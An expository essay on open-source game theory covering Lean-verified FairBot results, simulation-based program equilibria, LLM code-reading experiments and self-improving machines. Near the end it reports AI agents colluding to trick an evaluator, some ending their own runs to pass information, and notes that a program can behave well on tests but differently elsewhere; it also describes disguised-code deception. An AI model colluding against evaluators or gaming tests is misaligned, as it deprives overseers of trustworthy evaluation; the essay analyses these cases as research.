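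*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed treatment. Its agents search for proofs of up to k symbols in a system S, which is Peano arithmetic (PA) with added names for the two actions. It also cites a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns that covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose proof search is unlimited.

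Critch and colleagues assumed that proofs grow only linearly when the system describes them, but Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for S. If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. D3 is troublesome to prove on paper too, and this bounded form of it took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

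The weaker limit is enough to prove that two FairBots cooperate for all large k, but k may have to be impractically large. The proofs that S has to describe are at least about lg k symbols long, so the argument needs k to exceed roughly (lg k)¹⁶. Ignoring constants, this is true for every k only above about 3.5 × 10³² symbols. FairBots may well cooperate at far smaller values of k, but this theorem doesn't prove that they do.

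Duclaux and colleagues also settle one of the open matches, FairBot against CUPOD, for their system:

1. Exchanging the names of "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.
2. Exchanging them throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD, which defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates.
3. FairBot's search against CUPOD therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's search against FairBot does. The two agents make opposite moves in either case.
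4. S is sound, so FairBot cannot cooperate with an opponent that defects. FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, whatever k is.

The first step works because S is symmetric between the two actions. Its extra axiom is that one action is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which, and S refers to programs in a way that preserves the symmetry. In a system that codes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other. Critch and colleagues did not specify their proof system, so this argument does not answer their question for every system they had in mind.

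The Lean library also confirms that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough, contrary to the example in the 2022 paper.

Some matches remain open because an agent would have to prove that another agent's search fails. S can always prove this for a particular k, but the proof is sometimes longer than k. One example is a program that searches up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Since S is sound, no such proof exists within the limit, and the program defects. Any proof that the search fails and the program therefore defects must be longer than k, because the program would find one within the limit and cooperate.

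This affects the bounded PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues define, which runs both its searches in S with the same limit. Whether it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy depends on an unsolved problem, which is whether S can prove, in about n symbols, that no contradiction has a proof of up to n symbols. In their outcome tables, they assume that the proofs in question do not fit within the search limit, and they label these entries as conditional. The problem need not arise for every bounded PrudentBot, because a designer could still run the DefectBot test in PA+1, although Duclaux and colleagues write that agents with limited search have no stronger system to move to.

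### What the kernel does not check

Language models wrote most of the Lean source in about two months. This does not make the proofs less reliable, because the Lean kernel checks them regardless of who wrote them. Duclaux and colleagues add no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

A reader still has to trust both Lean and the logic library the project builds on, as well as ten definitions that fix what terms such as "proof length" and "plays" mean. If one of these definitions were wrong, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended. The Lean proof that S is sound also relies on principles much stronger than PA, so it would not persuade someone who shares Nelson's doubts.

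The English description of a checked theorem can also be wrong. Perini Brogi's introduction states the theorem for all frames of the required kind, omitting the word "finite" that appears in the formal definition, and the statement is false without it. For a counterexample, let the points be the whole numbers, with an arrow from each number to every larger one, and let P be false everywhere. Then □P is false everywhere, because every number has larger ones. So □P → P is true everywhere, and so is □(□P → P). Löb's axiom would then imply □P, which is false.

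Duclaux and colleagues did not run the two programs. They consider the searches impractical to carry out, so they prove what the programs would do.

### Do any players satisfy the premises?

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They describe their setup as artificial, mainly because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, but also because even the finite versions might take intractably long to compute. They see no direct implications for people, who can read each other only slightly. They consider governments and corporations closer analogues, but would still not apply the theorems to them straightforwardly. They think the theorems show that a better approach to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical. *Modal combat*,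 an introduction on LessWrong, calls its own assumptions "a bit overpowered" because it gives each player a halting oracle.

*Exchange of source code.* Cooperation can collapse if this premise fails. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they choose. For example, a player could publish FairBot's code but run DefectBot. They prove that if both players can make such replacements, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

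They also simulated partial information with eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it faced, and cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. In one version, which required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they had perfect information.

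These thresholds depend on the choice of programs, and the players know that their opponent is one of the eight. The version of FairBot for this setting is also no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation, because its signal may indicate programs that cooperate when its actual opponent does not.

Language models don't fit the assumption that an agent acts only on proofs in a known system. Two models could in principle exchange source code, since a model's weights and the code that runs them are a program. But a language model does not choose its words by searching for proofs, and nobody can list the axioms it reasons from. FairBots with different proof systems must share a base system that satisfies Löb's theorem, and without a list of axioms, nobody can check whether two language models do.

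Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, argues that opaque language-model agents cannot use existing schemes for cooperation between programs, because these schemes either require agents to read each other's source code or have not been implemented. Ondras instead proposes a wrapper that binds agents to the moves they commit to. The designer would then have to make every agent act through the wrapper, which is an engineering problem rather than a question about the agents' code.

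The proof that FairBots cooperate assumes that they carry out their chosen moves without error. Suppose a hardware fault reverses each FairBot's move 1 per cent of the time. If the FairBots' descriptions of each other include the fault, neither can prove that the other will cooperate, so both choose to defect. If the descriptions leave out the fault, both find the usual proof and choose to cooperate, but each has proved that the other will cooperate, which is false in 1 per cent of games. Critch and colleagues' version for randomised agents avoids this problem by replacing "the opponent cooperates" with a claim about the probability that the opponent cooperates.

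### Cooperation by simulation

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The ε chance of cooperating without simulating keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

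When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain averages 20 levels and exceeds 100 about 0.6 per cent of the time. The two programs can use different code and different values of ε.

The program loses a little to defectors, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. But opponents still do better by cooperating with it if ε is small. In the game where mutual cooperation is worth 2 points, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 3, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p points on average. If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's average is highest, at 2 points, when it always cooperates.

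| | FairBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the opponent's true code | the opponent's true code |
| Mathematical premises | the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3 | none about provability |
| Other premises | enough time to find the proof | simulations that end, and independent random numbers in each |
| Against DefectBot | defects, if its proof system is consistent | cooperates with probability ε |

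The simulations may not end if the opponent also runs simulations. Suppose the opponent simulates the program twice before every move. Each simulation of the program that doesn't cooperate outright then leads to two more. If ε is 5 per cent, the process ends only about 5 per cent of the time, so the program would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out.

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with the unlimited FairBot. PA can prove that the program is certain to cooperate if and only if FairBot cooperates with it. If FairBot looks for a proof of that certainty, its cooperation is equivalent to the provability of its cooperation, so it cooperates by Löb's theorem. A designer who chooses simulation therefore doesn't have to give up cooperation with agents that use proofs.

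### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs for such games. They first gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

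To keep models from relying on descriptive names, they removed comments and class names in one version and scrambled every name in another. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right for 88.0 per cent of the strategies in the first version and 84.2 per cent in the second.

An agent could use such a prediction instead of a proof and cooperate whenever it expects its opponent to. In the game with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, suppose it misjudges defectors and cooperators 16 per cent of the time each. A defector would average 1.32 points against it and a cooperator 1.68, so cooperators would still score higher.

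However, the measured accuracy is an average over strategies from a public library, none of which was written to fool a language model. An opponent that chooses its own code can look for a program that the model misreads and use it every time. No such program exists for FairBot if its proof system is sound.

In a second experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. In each run, the players rewrote their programs ten times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each program received the opponent's current code and then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take their opponent's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran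 ten repetitions.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first set of games and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The players still adapted to their opponents when they rewrote their programs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

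This is weak evidence about FairBot. Over ten rounds, a program can reward cooperation and punish defection by responding to past moves, without reading any code. The FairBot theorem concerns a single round, with no past moves to respond to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate evolution among the three types of player. In the Coin Game, the players told only to maximise their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative type and the deceptive type could each form a stable population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but a program equilibrium requires that no player could do better by switching to any other program, and the simulation compared only three sets of instructions. They also acknowledge that the players had perfect access to each other's code and that they did not use formal verification.

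Agents may also cooperate in ways that neither proofs nor exchanged programs explain. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. The theorems about FairBot do not explain this behaviour unless the agents acted on proofs about each other's code, and there is no evidence of that in the account.

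### Self-improvement by proof or by testing

The same choice between proof and weaker evidence arises for programs that rewrite themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The proof guarantees a benefit only if the axioms correctly describe the machine's hardware, its surroundings and what counts as a benefit. If the change would install a successor that also acts on proofs, the machine also faces the Löbian obstacle.

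The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 relies on tests instead of proofs, so it doesn't need a sound proof system or a formal description of the world. But tests cover only a sample of situations. A version that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests. If the machine tried 1,000 such versions, about 48 would pass every test by luck.

Those figures are based on the assumption that the tests resemble the tasks the program will face. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can behave well on every test input and differently on all others. Testing can deter this only if the player cannot tell real inputs from test inputs.
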